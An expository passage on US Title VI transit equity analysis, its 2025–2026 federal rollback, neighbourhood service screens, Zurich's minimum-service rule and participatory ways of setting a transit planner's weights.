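Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA, 2012) told agencies how to comply in a circular. Before a major change to routes or fares, larger agencies had to check for a *disparate impact*, meaning a heavier burden on people of colour, whether or not anyone intended it. They made a similar comparison for low-income riders. The FTA's *Title VI Service & Fare Equity Analyses* limits the requirement to agencies with at least 50 vehicles in peak service, in urban areas of at least 200,000 people. Bloomington, the setting for AlphaTransit, is too small for the requirement to apply.

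Suppose people of colour make up 40% of an agency's riders and 55% of the riders on the routes it plans to cut, a gap of 15 percentage points. Agencies set their own thresholds for this gap, so an agency with a threshold of 10 points would have to look for a less harmful alternative, while one with a threshold of 20 could go ahead. TransitCenter's *Revisiting federal Title VI regulations* calls the requirements "narrow, easily gamed, and insufficient".

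The comparison also sets no minimum level of service. If 40% of evening riders are people of colour, the agency could cancel every evening bus and still have a gap of zero. A reward that counts only equality has the same weakness.

Adegoke (2026) makes this objection in *How Your City Can Pass Its Federal Transit Equity Test*, using a study of Baltimore, Philadelphia, Nashville and Dallas. The researchers first identified "transit deserts", neighbourhoods where the need for public transport exceeds the supply. They then checked whether each one had a route within walking distance, enough homes near stops, a bus every 30 minutes at rush hour, at least 12 hours of service a day, and a decent number of jobs within 45 minutes. A neighbourhood that failed three of the five tests counted as unserved.

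None of Philadelphia's flagged neighbourhoods failed the researchers' screen, compared with about four in ten in Dallas and more than half in Nashville. Comparing neighbourhoods can therefore flag places where service is adequate, and show no disparity between places where it is equally poor. But the screen also has gaps. A route that runs from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. passes its 12-hour test, but doesn't serve the worker in Adegoke's opening example, whose shift ends at 11 p.m., four hours after the last bus.

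### The law after June 2026

The federal government no longer enforces the disparate-impact standard in transport. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the Department of Transportation (2026) followed with a rule that took effect on June 11, 2026. The rule still forbids intentional discrimination, but the department says it will not act on a disparate impact alone and that agencies no longer need to include policies on such impacts in their submissions.

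The rule did not withdraw the 2012 circular, and the FTA's website still listed it in late July. However, Public Advocates, a civil rights group, notes in *Preserving Disparate Impact for Transit* that the rescinded regulations were the basis for the circular's requirements. Adegoke's October 2026 article still describes the analysis as a legal duty, which seems out of date in practice because an agency that skipped it would be unlikely to face a federal penalty. State law may differ. California has a parallel law, and Public Advocates is telling agencies there about their duties under it.

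Poor riders already had weaker protection because Title VI does not mention income. The FTA had also withdrawn its separate environmental justice guidance in September 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *FTA Withdrew its Environmental Justice Guidance*.

The Department of Transportation bases the change partly on *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a 2001 Supreme Court case. The Court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. It assumed without deciding that regulations could go further, but it did not let private citizens sue to enforce them. The department also argues that fear of liability pushes agencies to treat racial groups differently, which the Constitution usually forbids. It accepts that data on unequal outcomes can help reveal intentional discrimination, and agencies should still keep such data.

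Opponents say planning can do serious harm without anyone intending it. In a March 2026 letter, members of Congress urged the department to withdraw the rule, or at least to let the public comment first (Office of Rep. Simon, 2026). The department issued the rule without a comment period.

The old standard's effect is hard to judge. The department opened about 330 Title VI complaints between 2021 and 2025 but did not record how many concerned disparate impacts. Still, failing to meet the requirement could have serious consequences. According to Public Advocates, a rail link to Oakland's airport lost federal funding because the agency had not done an equity analysis. The paperwork was modest. The FTA estimates that each of 100 larger agencies spends 45 hours a year on its whole Title VI submission.

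The legal change also affects how an agency might correct a reward. Under the department's reasoning, a planner that gave extra weight to riders of a particular race could itself count as intentional discrimination. Weights based on income, car ownership or current quality of service seem safer, and a minimum level of service for every district avoids sorting people by race.

The Swiss canton of Zurich has a floor of this kind. Its public transport ordinance generally entitles a built-up area to a stop once its residents, jobs and student places add up to at least 300. The area counts as served if a bus or tram stop is within 400 metres, or a railway station within 750. Unlike the Title VI analysis, this rule would stop a planner from leaving every outlying village equally without service. However, a hamlet with a total of 290 has no such entitlement, and a nearby stop doesn't guarantee a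 bus at 11 p.m.

### Asking people to set the weights

Residents can also state their priorities directly. Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2021) asked people in the Amsterdam region which transport projects the government should fund from a limited public budget. Projects for cyclists, pedestrians and road safety did better in these choices than in a standard cost-benefit analysis, which favoured projects for cars. So people deciding how to spend public money may not choose the projects that rank highest when individual benefits are added up. The exercise did not isolate fairness between neighbourhoods.

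*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes how people helped shape an algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to local organisations. The quickest trip is often to an organisation near the donor, but the greatest need may be further away.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty and time since the last donation, among other factors. The researchers used each person's answers to build a model of that person's priorities. For every new donation, each model ranks the possible recipients, and a recipient gets more points the higher it ranks. The charity's dispatcher sees the recipients with the most points first. Participants also discussed how much each group's votes should count, and gave the most weight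 to the staff's.

When the researchers ran the algorithm on past donations, it divided food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants also felt that their models represented their beliefs. These results are encouraging, but the deliveries were simulated, and the participants were few and already involved with the charity. A bus agency would find it harder to recruit the people missing from its data, such as someone who never travels because there is no bus.

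Stated priorities can also change. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On the controversial pairs, participants changed their answers roughly 10 to 20 percent of the time, even though the patients were the same.

Small changes of this kind can greatly alter the plan an optimiser produces. In the city with ten buses and constant returns, if a resident counted each outskirts rider as 2.9 centre riders one week and 3.1 the next, the optimiser would move every bus from the centre to the outskirts. Few people who gave either answer would want all the buses in one area, but they could discover this only by seeing the map. Houston's board changed its plan at that stage, while Boston's school district had to withdraw its timetable after parents saw the new start times.
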